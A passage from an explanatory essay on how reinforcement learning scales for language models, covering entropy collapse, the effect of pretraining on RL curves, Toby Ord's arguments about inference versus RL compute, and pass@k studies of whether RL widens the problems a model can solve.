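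These results limit the law's scope more than they refute it. Cui and colleagues stated it for runs that do nothing to preserve entropy, and they warned that it may not be universal. Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already probable and rises when it reinforces rare ones. To get past the ceiling, they developed KL-Cov, a method that penalizes the tokens that contribute most to the fall. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for their code, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics tests above that of ordinary GRPO by 2.0 points for a 7B model and 6.4 points for a 32B model. On AIME 2024, the 32B model scored 21.8% with GRPO and 36.8% with KL-Cov.

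*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a single set-up. Under GRPO, the test score levelled off after about 175 steps, when the model's entropy had largely run out, but it kept improving under a method that held entropy stable. In such cases the plateau comes from training using up the variety in the model's outputs. Cui and colleagues likewise argue that the ceiling is not an intrinsic limit of RL.

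Entropy per token may also be the wrong quantity to measure. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely strategies with its first token and then writes 1,000 more. The choice adds 0.69 to the entropy of the whole answer but less than 0.001 to the average per token. A model could therefore come to use only one strategy with almost no visible change in that average.

Shen and colleagues measured both kinds of entropy in a chess model with 50 million parameters. During RL, the entropy of its move choices fell from 1.37 to 0.71, but the entropy of its reasoning tokens fell only from 0.54 to 0.49. Liu's derivation concerns the entropy of strategies, so it could hold in the ScaleRL runs even though token entropy did not predict which runs would do better.

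### How pretraining affects the RL curve

Khatri and colleagues mostly varied the recipe and kept the base model the same. Shen and colleagues instead varied the base model. They pretrained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games, then gave selected models the same supervised fine-tuning and the same RL on chess puzzles. Their main analysis covers 36 RL runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

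Their joint law predicts pass@1 after RL from the pretraining and the amount of RL compute C:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the moves in games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_ref is a reference amount of compute, 10^20 floating-point operations. The first term, f(L), is the model's accuracy at C_ref. The second term adds g(N, T) for every tenfold increase in RL compute.

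Models with lower pretraining loss tend to be more accurate after RL. The rank correlation between loss and accuracy, which compares only the order of the runs, has a magnitude of 0.93 at 10^16 operations of RL compute and 0.99 at 10^20. In the fitted formula, reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises pass@1 at 10^20 operations from about 14% to 24%. These figures are for puzzles of intermediate difficulty, which no model was close to mastering.

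More pretraining data also makes the RL curve steeper. At a given model size, ten times as much data adds roughly 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Model size has a smaller effect.

To test the law, Shen and colleagues removed each run in turn, refitted the law to the other 35 and predicted the missing RL curve. The typical error was about one percentage point when they used the measured pretraining loss, and about two when they predicted the loss too. It was nearly five points when they left out every 680-million-parameter run and predicted them from smaller models. The law is therefore accurate within the range they studied and less accurate beyond it. It has no plateau because it is log-linear in RL compute.

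Only the ten runs with 20-million-parameter models were long enough to begin levelling off. Sigmoids fitted to these runs had ceilings ranging from 0.12 to 0.47, and a straight line in pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. The models had the same architecture and went through the same later training, so the difference in pretraining is the obvious explanation. But with only ten runs, the exact relation is uncertain. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.73, which suggests that a few widely separated runs account for much of the good linear fit.

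Shen and colleagues checked whether the pattern extends to mathematics by pretraining a 1B-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then ran RL for up to 3,000 steps. On 500 held-out problems, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again did better after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. These results support both parts of the joint law outside chess, though for only one model size. They did not estimate ceilings for these runs, so the evidence that the plateau follows pretraining comes from small chess models.

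### What the plateau says about selection

If RL selects among answers the base model can already produce, better pretraining should raise the plateau. A base model that predicts expert work more accurately should give good answers more probability, so RL has better answers to select from. In the chess experiments, before RL, pretraining loss predicted pass@16 better than it predicted pass@1. It also predicted pass@1 better after RL than before. Both patterns would follow if pretraining determined which solutions a model could find and RL made it find them more reliably.

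But the rival view also predicts that better pretraining will help. A model that represents chess positions or equations well should learn new methods more easily, just as a student who knows algebra well learns calculus faster. A correlation between pretraining and the plateau therefore can't show which explanation is correct.

The effect of the recipe doesn't refute selection either, because better training may find good answers that were already within the model's reach but that poor training failed to select. The effect does refute the simpler claim that the level at which a run flattens is a fixed property of the base model.

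Models with similar coverage before RL can improve by different amounts under it. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares checkpoints after different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. Before RL, all of them could solve between 89.7% and 93.2% of problems within 64 attempts (pass@64). A checkpoint fine-tuned for one pass through the data kept enough entropy to improve under RL. Checkpoints with too little entropy gave nearly identical answers in each group of eight and stagnated.

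A plateau that a run reaches is therefore a lower bound on what its base model can be trained to do. It is not an upper bound, because a recipe that nobody has tried might do better. A fitted plateau well above the measured scores is not a lower bound either, because no run has reached it. The 100,000 GPU-hour run used large batches and answers of up to 14,000 tokens, and it came close to its fitted plateau of 0.645. The run with longer answers used small batches and had the same fitted plateau. Khatri and colleagues list no run that combined large batches with the longer answers, so the same 8B model might well have gone higher.

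## How much of the gain comes from longer answers, and what does the rest cost?

RL usually makes a model's answers longer, so part of the improvement may come from using more computation on each question. In a comparison of two Claude models, longer answers accounted for between 63% and 92% of the gain. Models also improve when answer length is held equal, but more slowly. On OpenAI's early charts, ten times as much RL compute gave roughly the same benefit as letting the model think three times as long.

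### How accuracy can rise without new skill

If a model's first draft is right on 40% of problems and each check corrects half of the remaining mistakes, accuracy is 70% after one check, 85% after two and 92.5% after three. RL that only made the model check more often would raise its accuracy without making it better at drafting or checking.

Longer answers therefore complicate the test of mode selection. The accuracy of the base model's best mode is estimated from answers of the length the base model normally writes. If RL lengthens the answers in that mode, pass@1 can exceed the estimate even if the model has learned no new method. A fairer test would compare the models at the same number of tokens. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) has discussed the related idea of adjusting a model's score for what it spends on a task.

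### The o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). One chart plotted o1's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME against RL compute, and another plotted it against inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. Accuracy rose smoothly in both charts, but their horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers.

When OpenAI released o3, the successor to o1, in April 2025, it reported that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning another tenfold and still saw clear gains (OpenAI, 2025). A chart in the launch video showed o1 and o3 on a single rising trend. These charts became well-known evidence that RL keeps working at larger scales. But they don't show how long the answers were at each point in training, so the training curves may include gains from longer thinking.

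### How Ord reads the charts

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared the slopes. Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used a later version of the o1 charts with labelled axes, which confirmed that each covered a hundredfold increase in compute. The first three columns below give his readings, and the last two follow from them by arithmetic:

| Chart | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
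|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 7,400 times |

Ord's rule of thumb is that it takes 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. His own chart readings give somewhat less than 10,000, and the result is sensitive to small errors in those readings. If o1's accuracy had risen by 40 points during training instead of 33, the estimate would be 1,000 times as much RL compute.

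For smaller steps, the rule equates ten times as much RL compute with about three times as much inference. Ord checked this by comparing how many tokens different models needed to reach the same score. The o3 model used about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needed a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, but that supports the rule only if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, which Ord could not confirm.

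Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last, and two earlier studies suggest that matching that gain takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Ord doubles the number of tenfold increases from three to six, which gives a factor of a million for RL. This estimate is the weakest part of the argument, because one of the two studies concerned board games and the doubling magnifies any error in the conversion from pretraining to inference.

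He concludes that RL has been good value only because spending on it started very low. Once it costs as much as pretraining, further tenfold increases will soon become unaffordable, and most later gains will have to come from longer answers, which raise the cost of every use of the model, whereas a developer pays for training once.

The research organisation Epoch AI agreed in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), that inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, but considered the data too thin for a firm exchange rate between training and inference compute. The charts contain few points, and the slope depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, which is a good reason not to assume that OpenAI's early slope applies generally. However, those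 experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, and ScaleRL's performance eventually plateaued.

### How Ord divides the gain

In another essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord separated the effect of RL from that of longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he took to be its base model. He drew a trend line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far the older model fell below it. That gap is the gain at equal length, and he attributed the rest to longer answers:

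| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

In August 2025, Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute roughly half the gain to training and half to longer answers. It measured the effect of training alone by using Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking. But even then, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training came from length. Ord's method corrects for this. If Anthropic had also improved the base model in other ways, the part due to RL would be smaller still.

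The percentages nevertheless depend on the order in which the two changes are counted. Suppose that these were the scores on MATH level 5:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40% | 42% |
| After RL | 46% | 74% |

If we count the gain from RL first, RL gets 6 points and length gets 28, which is Ord's split. If we count length first, length gets only 2 points and RL gets 32. Most of the gain in this illustration requires both, because only the trained model can make good use of a long answer. Ord agrees that RL taught the model to use longer reasoning. But he had no scores for the older model at the longer lengths, so we can't tell from his data how much that model would have gained from them.

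OpenAI's o1 results suggest that a model would gain little from extra computation without further reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, scored 9.3% with one attempt and 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt. Voting differs from reasoning for longer within one answer, but these figures show that a large increase in computation is not enough on its own to match o1's score.

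Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that it's hard to tell o1's reasoning from brute force by looking at a straight line on a logarithmic axis. For o1-preview, an early version of o1, voting over 64 attempts added 12 points, while a 64-fold increase in compute on the o1 inference chart corresponds to about 54 points. Longer reasoning therefore raised the score much more than repeated attempts with voting.

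### Improvement at equal or shorter length

If RL only lengthened answers, a trained model would do no better at a fixed length. OpenAI reported that o3 outperformed o1 in ChatGPT at equal latency and cost. This is only an approximate test, because a model that is cheaper to run can write more tokens for the same money. Ord's comparison is more direct because it counts tokens, and it shows o3 needing a third as many as o1 for the same score. At 30 points per tenfold increase in inference, that equals an advantage of about 14 points at equal length. Some of that advantage may come from a newer base model instead of RL.

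The Aryabhata 2 run is stronger evidence that RL can improve accuracy without longer answers. The model's entrance-exam scores rose while its answers became less than half as long, although its AIME score did not rise. The model could already reason at length before this training, so the training may have removed unnecessary steps.

Commercial models have also become more efficient. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, according to Epoch AI. The cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RL, since the developers may have changed the base model and much else.

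Longer answers don't always help. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, cite several studies in which accuracy fell, or rose and then fell, as reasoning got longer. They also tested five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. On sums of many numbers, accuracy decayed on a scale of about 26 numbers for the 1.5B model and 364 for the 70B model. The larger models were more reliable, yet their correct answers were about as long as the smaller models' on problems of the same size. This was an effect of model size, not of RL.

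### Longer answers or larger tasks?

Laber and colleagues also found that correct answers get longer as problems get larger, so some of the growth in token use may come from models taking on larger tasks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, develops this point in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). A person who takes twice as long over a task twice as large is working just as efficiently. Greenblatt would therefore use the term "inference scaling" only when a model's cost rises relative to what a human would charge for the same task.

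Suppose one model does a one-hour job for $3 and its successor does a ten-hour job for $30. If human labour costs $100 an hour, both models cost 3% as much as a person. The successor uses ten times as much computation, but a developer could repeat this progress without making AI more expensive than human work. If the successor instead spent $30 on the one-hour job, it would cost 30% as much as a person, and another tenfold increase would make it three times as expensive as a person.

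Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but he illustrates this with invented data. Ord replied with METR's measurements of cost against the length of task that models can complete. The curves for OpenAI's models crossed, except for o1-preview's, which was worse throughout, so newer models were not cheaper at every task length. Greenblatt answered that METR had produced the curves by cutting agents off early, which doesn't show what they could do if they planned for a small budget, and Ord agreed. The exchange doesn't settle the question for agents, but it weakens any inference from rising token use alone.

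Some models now benefit from more computation than they ever used on a task in training. James Tillman, in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), calls this "compute extrapolation" and expects better management of long contexts and teams of agents to extend it. If they do, a developer would not need to run RL at every length the model will later use.

### How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach

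Ord's other argument concerns information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he compares how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in RL. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits.

The average information from a pass-or-fail result peaks at 1 bit per attempt, when half of the attempts succeed. At a success rate of 1%, it is only 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is the expected failure.

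In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates that it provides about 3 bits for most of the process, once the model can predict much of the text. An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit in total, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than the 3 bits in pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the difference is about three million times.

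But selection needs very little information. Selecting a mode with a weight of 0.1, such as the careful mode in the earlier illustration, takes log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. Rewards could provide that much in four attempts at a 50% success rate, or in 41 attempts at 1%. Real training needs more attempts because each result depends partly on luck. If the careful mode succeeds 70% of the time and the alternative 50%, each careful attempt gives about 0.12 bits of evidence distinguishing the two. Reaching 3.3 bits therefore takes about 28 careful attempts, or 280 attempts in all if the model uses that mode a tenth of the time.

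R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could carry at most 5.3 million bits, enough to pick one of ten equally likely modes separately for each of 1.6 million problems. Those bits could in principle also specify more than 1,700 new methods, if describing each method takes 1,000 tokens at 3 bits per token. But they could not replace pretraining, which at the same rate provides about 30 trillion bits over 10 trillion tokens. Millions of rewards could therefore refine a model's methods, but not teach it a broad new body of facts.

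These figures are upper limits on the information in the rewards, and a model may use only a small part of it. A limit on this information also doesn't set a limit on skill. Go programs became superhuman by learning from wins and losses, because a player with enough computation can work out a great deal from simple rules. Ord hypothesizes that RL produces deep skill in the tasks it trains but little breadth beyond them. He adds that rewards for partial success could carry more than 1 bit, and that much of what pretraining teaches is of little use.

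Inefficiency alone also doesn't explain why RL curves rise slowly. If a model learned 1,000 times less from each attempt, the curve would move to the right on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope. Longer answers can reduce the slope. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many attempts.

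### Epoch AI's forecast and what followed

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that growth in compute for reasoning training, which is largely RL, would slow within about a year. OpenAI had increased this compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which were released four months apart. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 floating-point operations, while the largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10^26. At a tenfold increase every three to five months, RL would close that gap in seven to eleven months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. At 16 points per tenfold increase, the yearly gain would fall from about 48 points to 10.

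Elon Musk's company xAI reached this stage almost at once. A chart from the company in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November, Ord believed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. Developers publish too little about RL compute for us to tell whether its growth then slowed to fourfold a year. In January, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) still attributed major gains to rapid increases in RL compute.

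The slowdown in capabilities that Epoch AI thought might follow did not come. Its index of frontier models rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with 8 before, and in November 2026 Tillman still credited test-time scaling with faster progress. Models did not always need more total compute to improve. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, below Epoch AI's figure for the largest runs of early 2025. Epoch AI had noted that better data and algorithms could keep models improving after compute growth slowed.

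### A limit of money or a limit of ability

Ord's argument is about what developers can afford. Suppose that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same 16 points, and measure cost relative to pretraining:

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | From 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| From 0.1 to 1 | From 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
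| From 1 to 10 | From 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| From 10 to 100 | From 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

The first step costs almost nothing and the last costs nearly ten times the previous total, yet the model learns equally well at every step. A developer who stops after the second step does so for lack of money, not because the model has reached its ceiling. The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

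Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops roughly five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first completes it would cost $500 two years later. The high cost of longer answers may therefore delay wide use of an ability without preventing it.

If a model had reached a limit of ability, its accuracy at a fixed answer length would stop rising however much RL compute the developer added. The o1 and o3 charts don't show this flattening over the range they cover. Accuracy did flatten in the 100,000 GPU-hour ScaleRL run, where doubling the compute under a constant length limit added almost nothing. In another run, though, a longer limit raised the fitted plateau.

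## Do long runs widen the set of problems a model can solve?

RL can raise a model's accuracy without adding to the set of problems the model can solve. In tests with many attempts per problem, RL has often shrunk that set slightly in mathematics but enlarged it on some tasks where the base model rarely succeeds. Both results could come from selection, in which RL only makes some answers the base model can already produce more likely. Most of these tests used training runs of a few hundred steps, so they are weak evidence about the longest runs.

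### What a thousand attempts can detect

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@1024 on that problem is about 0.64. If it solves it once in 100,000 attempts, its pass@1024 is about 0.01. Pass@1 is close to zero in both cases, so it is hard to see the difference from pass@1 alone.

Coverage at 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) changes most when a problem's success rate crosses about one in 1,000. If RL raises the rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, pass@1024 on that problem rises by 63 points and pass@1 by less than a tenth of a point. The reverse change lowers both by the same amounts. The change in coverage on a whole test depends on how many problems move each way.

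To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When k equals n, the formula gives 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did, so the last point on a pass@k curve is based on a single yes-or-no result per problem. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

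### Base models that overtook their trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL on mathematics. They gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem on two small competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC23, and mostly 128 on larger tests. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every test as attempts increased, typically at tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

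The trained models solved few problems that the base models missed. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, a fine-tuned 7B model solved 23 before RL and 20 after, including only one it had not solved before.

Yue and colleagues also followed a 7B model through 450 steps of GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics:

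| Step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage of the test problems hardly changed in the first 150 steps, when most of the gain in test accuracy occurred. After that, coverage fell by more than 4 points, while accuracy rose by only 3 points on the test problems but 16 on the training problems. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the training set about 29 times, so overfitting may explain part of the lost coverage. The run was also short, with about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. ProRL reported wider coverage on some tasks, but after about 2,000 steps.

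Reduced randomness does not fully explain the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained lower. The test was also able to detect real gains. A 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if imitation had taught it new methods.

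Their further claim, that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning paths, relies partly on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text's tokens are, on average, under a model. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, as did the base model's own most typical answers. But this check covered only two AIME problems, and averaging can hide a decisive, unlikely step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of one in 100,000 raises perplexity by only about 1% but makes the whole solution 100,000 times less likely.

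### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The standard objection to these comparisons is that a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) are correct. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

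One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RL. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 attempts under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning. The gap was larger on the 2025 test, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on MATH500 and AMC23, because the base model soon found correct solutions too, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

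Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for five of the six similarly hard AIME problems they could judge. The trained model's figures were 23 of 25 and four of six.

Such judgements can be hard. Yue and colleagues present as correct one base-model solution to a problem about the possessions of a town's 900 residents. The method is sound, but the model gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when adding four totals, and later gets 805 instead of 905 when adding two other numbers. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. A strict judge would reject this solution, although the model evidently knew how to solve the problem.

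An automatic judge can err in either direction. Suppose the base model reaches a right answer through bad reasoning 20 times in 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions. There is a 64% chance that it accepts at least one, which would make the base model look better than it is. A judge that rejects valid but abbreviated solutions would make the base model look worse. Wen and colleagues found the AIME gap whether they required one, most or all of the judge's verdicts to be favourable, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Their results are good evidence of wider coverage for one model on 60 problems.

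Yue and colleagues also found that base models overtook trained ones in programming, where lucky guesses are much rarer, so guessing cannot fully explain this result. But Wen and colleagues point to a different model whose developers reported higher coverage after RL, most clearly in programming.

The stricter measure does not by itself contradict the selection account. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning if it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. For example, suppose 10% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, and 90% of these reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall success rate is then 18%. With large groups, correct reasoning receives an average advantage of +1.87 and flawed reasoning receives −0.21. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, but only if the model already produces some.

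This can work slowly. After 180 steps of their own training run, nearly all answers to the easier training problems were correct, but a substantial share still rested on flawed reasoning. Once every attempt in a group gets the right answer, the reward no longer distinguishes good arguments from bad ones.

### Coverage can move either way

Cheng and colleagues drew 1,024 attempts per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base and from two versions of it after 200 steps of RL, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code:

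| Test | Pass@16, base | Pass@16, maths RL | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, maths RL | Pass@1024, maths and code RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.4% | 67.2% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.2% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 42.7% | 46.3% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.1% | 84.5% | 100% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
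| BoxNet (puzzles) | 17.9% | 28.7% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Several of these changes are small. After RL on mathematics, the model lost two problems on AIME 2024 and gained two on AIME 2025. On CodeContests, it gained two of 377 problems. Adding code to the training reduced the number it solved by ten, even though its pass@1 rose from 20% to 32%. GPQA Diamond can't measure coverage at this k, because its questions have four choices and random guessing would find the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time.

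BoxNet, from the Reasoning Gym collection, is the exception. Coverage on it rose by 17 points after RL on mathematics alone and by 33 points with code added, although neither training set was drawn from it. After RL on mathematics, the model solved as many problems in 64 attempts as the base model did in 1,024. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already been fine-tuned, also gained coverage on BoxNet after RL on mathematics, but its pass@1 fell.

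The base model might still match the trained one with more attempts. Its BoxNet coverage rose by about 4 points when attempts increased from 256 to 1,024. If each further fourfold increase added 4 points, coverage would reach 51% at roughly 400,000 attempts per problem. That is far more than anyone would normally test, but training could still be reweighting correct answers, however rarely the base model produced them.

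The sampling settings make the comparison harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If the model is choosing between two tokens and temperature is applied first, as is usual, these settings exclude the less likely token when its original probability is below about 11%. RL that raised such a token from 5% to 15% would make it available to the sampler. Coverage could then jump on problems that need that token, even though the base model already gave it a 5% probability.

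### Sixteen attempts and Muse Spark

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that a commercial model's pass@1 and coverage (pass@16) on the training data both grew log-linearly with RL steps. Accuracy on a separate set of tasks also rose smoothly. Meta concluded that RL had made the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning.

Sixteen attempts per problem are too few to support a claim about rare solutions. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it in 16, so RL could eliminate hundreds of such solutions with little visible effect on pass@16. In Cheng and colleagues' results, RL on mathematics raised pass@16 but lowered pass@1024 on MATH500 and AIME 2024.

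Selection alone could also produce both of Meta's training curves. In the earlier illustration with evenly spread starting success rates, it makes pass@1 rise log-linearly. Once training is under way, pass@16 rises at nearly the same rate, because most problems the model has yet to learn have success rates far below one in 16.

Meta's account does not give the scores or the number of steps. Without them, we can't tell whether pass@16 rose by two points or thirty, how close it was to 100%, or whether the run was long compared with R1-Zero or ProRL. The same number of steps may also take different amounts of computation, since Meta says the model's answers on some tests got longer, then shorter, then longer again.

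The held-out result makes it unlikely that simple memorization of the training problems explains all of the progress. But Meta describes the result as a gain in accuracy, and accuracy can rise while coverage falls, as it did in Yue and colleagues' run.

### Unfamiliar routes

Comparing how the models solve problems is a more direct way to look for new abilities. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a route absent from 16 answers by the base model, and their examples help to interpret this finding.

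One question asked for the places where one text pattern occurs within a set distance of another. All 16 of the base model's answers compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, a much faster standard technique. The base model could still use binary search up to about 17% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level, even though none of its 16 answers did. A rise from 17% to 69% would mean that training made the model use a method it already had more often.

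In another programming question, the base model's 16 answers used three approaches, one of which combined binary search with comparisons of neighbouring values. After RL, all 16 answers used that approach. The base model could therefore apply binary search to at least one problem of this general kind, and RL may have extended its use to others.

A useful comparison would be a second set of 16 base answers, which would also contain some routes missing from the first. If the RL model's answers contained more such routes, only the excess could be an effect of RL. That excess would show a change in how often routes appear, but showing that a route was new would require many more base samples.

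### How reweighting alone can widen or narrow coverage

Cheng and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which strategy selection must change coverage. It builds on their earlier result that RL keeps only the strategies that training favours most, in the same relative proportions as in the base model. The theorem also assumes that the model executes every strategy perfectly, so an attempt succeeds exactly when it uses a valid strategy.

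Suppose that on a new problem the base model almost always uses strategy X, but uses Y once in 1,000 attempts and Z once in 100,000. RL then raises the probabilities of Y and Z by the same factor until the model uses only those two, with Z about 1% of the time. RL has added no strategy, but pass@1024 rises from 1% to almost 100% if only Z works, and falls from 100% to zero if only X works.

The theorem extends this to a whole test with N attempts per problem. It uses a share of problems, α, which can be any fraction. For N = 1,024 and α = 20%, it gives these two results:

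- Coverage falls by more than 10 points if RL removes every valid strategy on at least 20% of problems, and the base model's chance of choosing a valid one was 0.29% or less on at most 5% of problems.
- Coverage rises by more than 5 points if the base model's chance was at most 0.024% on at least 20% of problems, and after RL the chance is 0.29% or less on at most 5% of problems.

The thresholds come from simple bounds. A model whose chance of solving a problem on one attempt is at most 0.024%, or 1/(4N), fails all N attempts at least three quarters of the time. In the second case, the base model therefore misses at least 15% of the problems. If the chance is above 0.29%, or ln(4/α)/N, the probability of failing every attempt is less than 5%. The trained model misses at most the 5% of problems below that threshold, plus less than 5% from bad luck on the rest, so its total is under 10%, more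 than 5 points lower than the base model's.

The theorem shows that a change in coverage does not prove a change in the library of strategies, but it doesn't show that reweighting caused any particular change. The BoxNet result after RL on mathematics does not meet the theorem's conditions for a rise in coverage. Those conditions imply that the trained model misses less than α/2 of the problems and the base model misses at least 3α/4. The trained model missed 49%, so α would have to exceed 98% and the base model would have to miss at least 73%, but the base model missed 66%. Reweighting could still be the cause, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The larger rise after RL on mathematics and code is compatible with the conditions.

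### Rare moves in chess

Every chess position has a limited number of legal moves and a known best one, so researchers can see which rarely chosen moves RL promotes. Shen and colleagues did this with their small chess models, using the fine-tuned model as the starting point for comparison.

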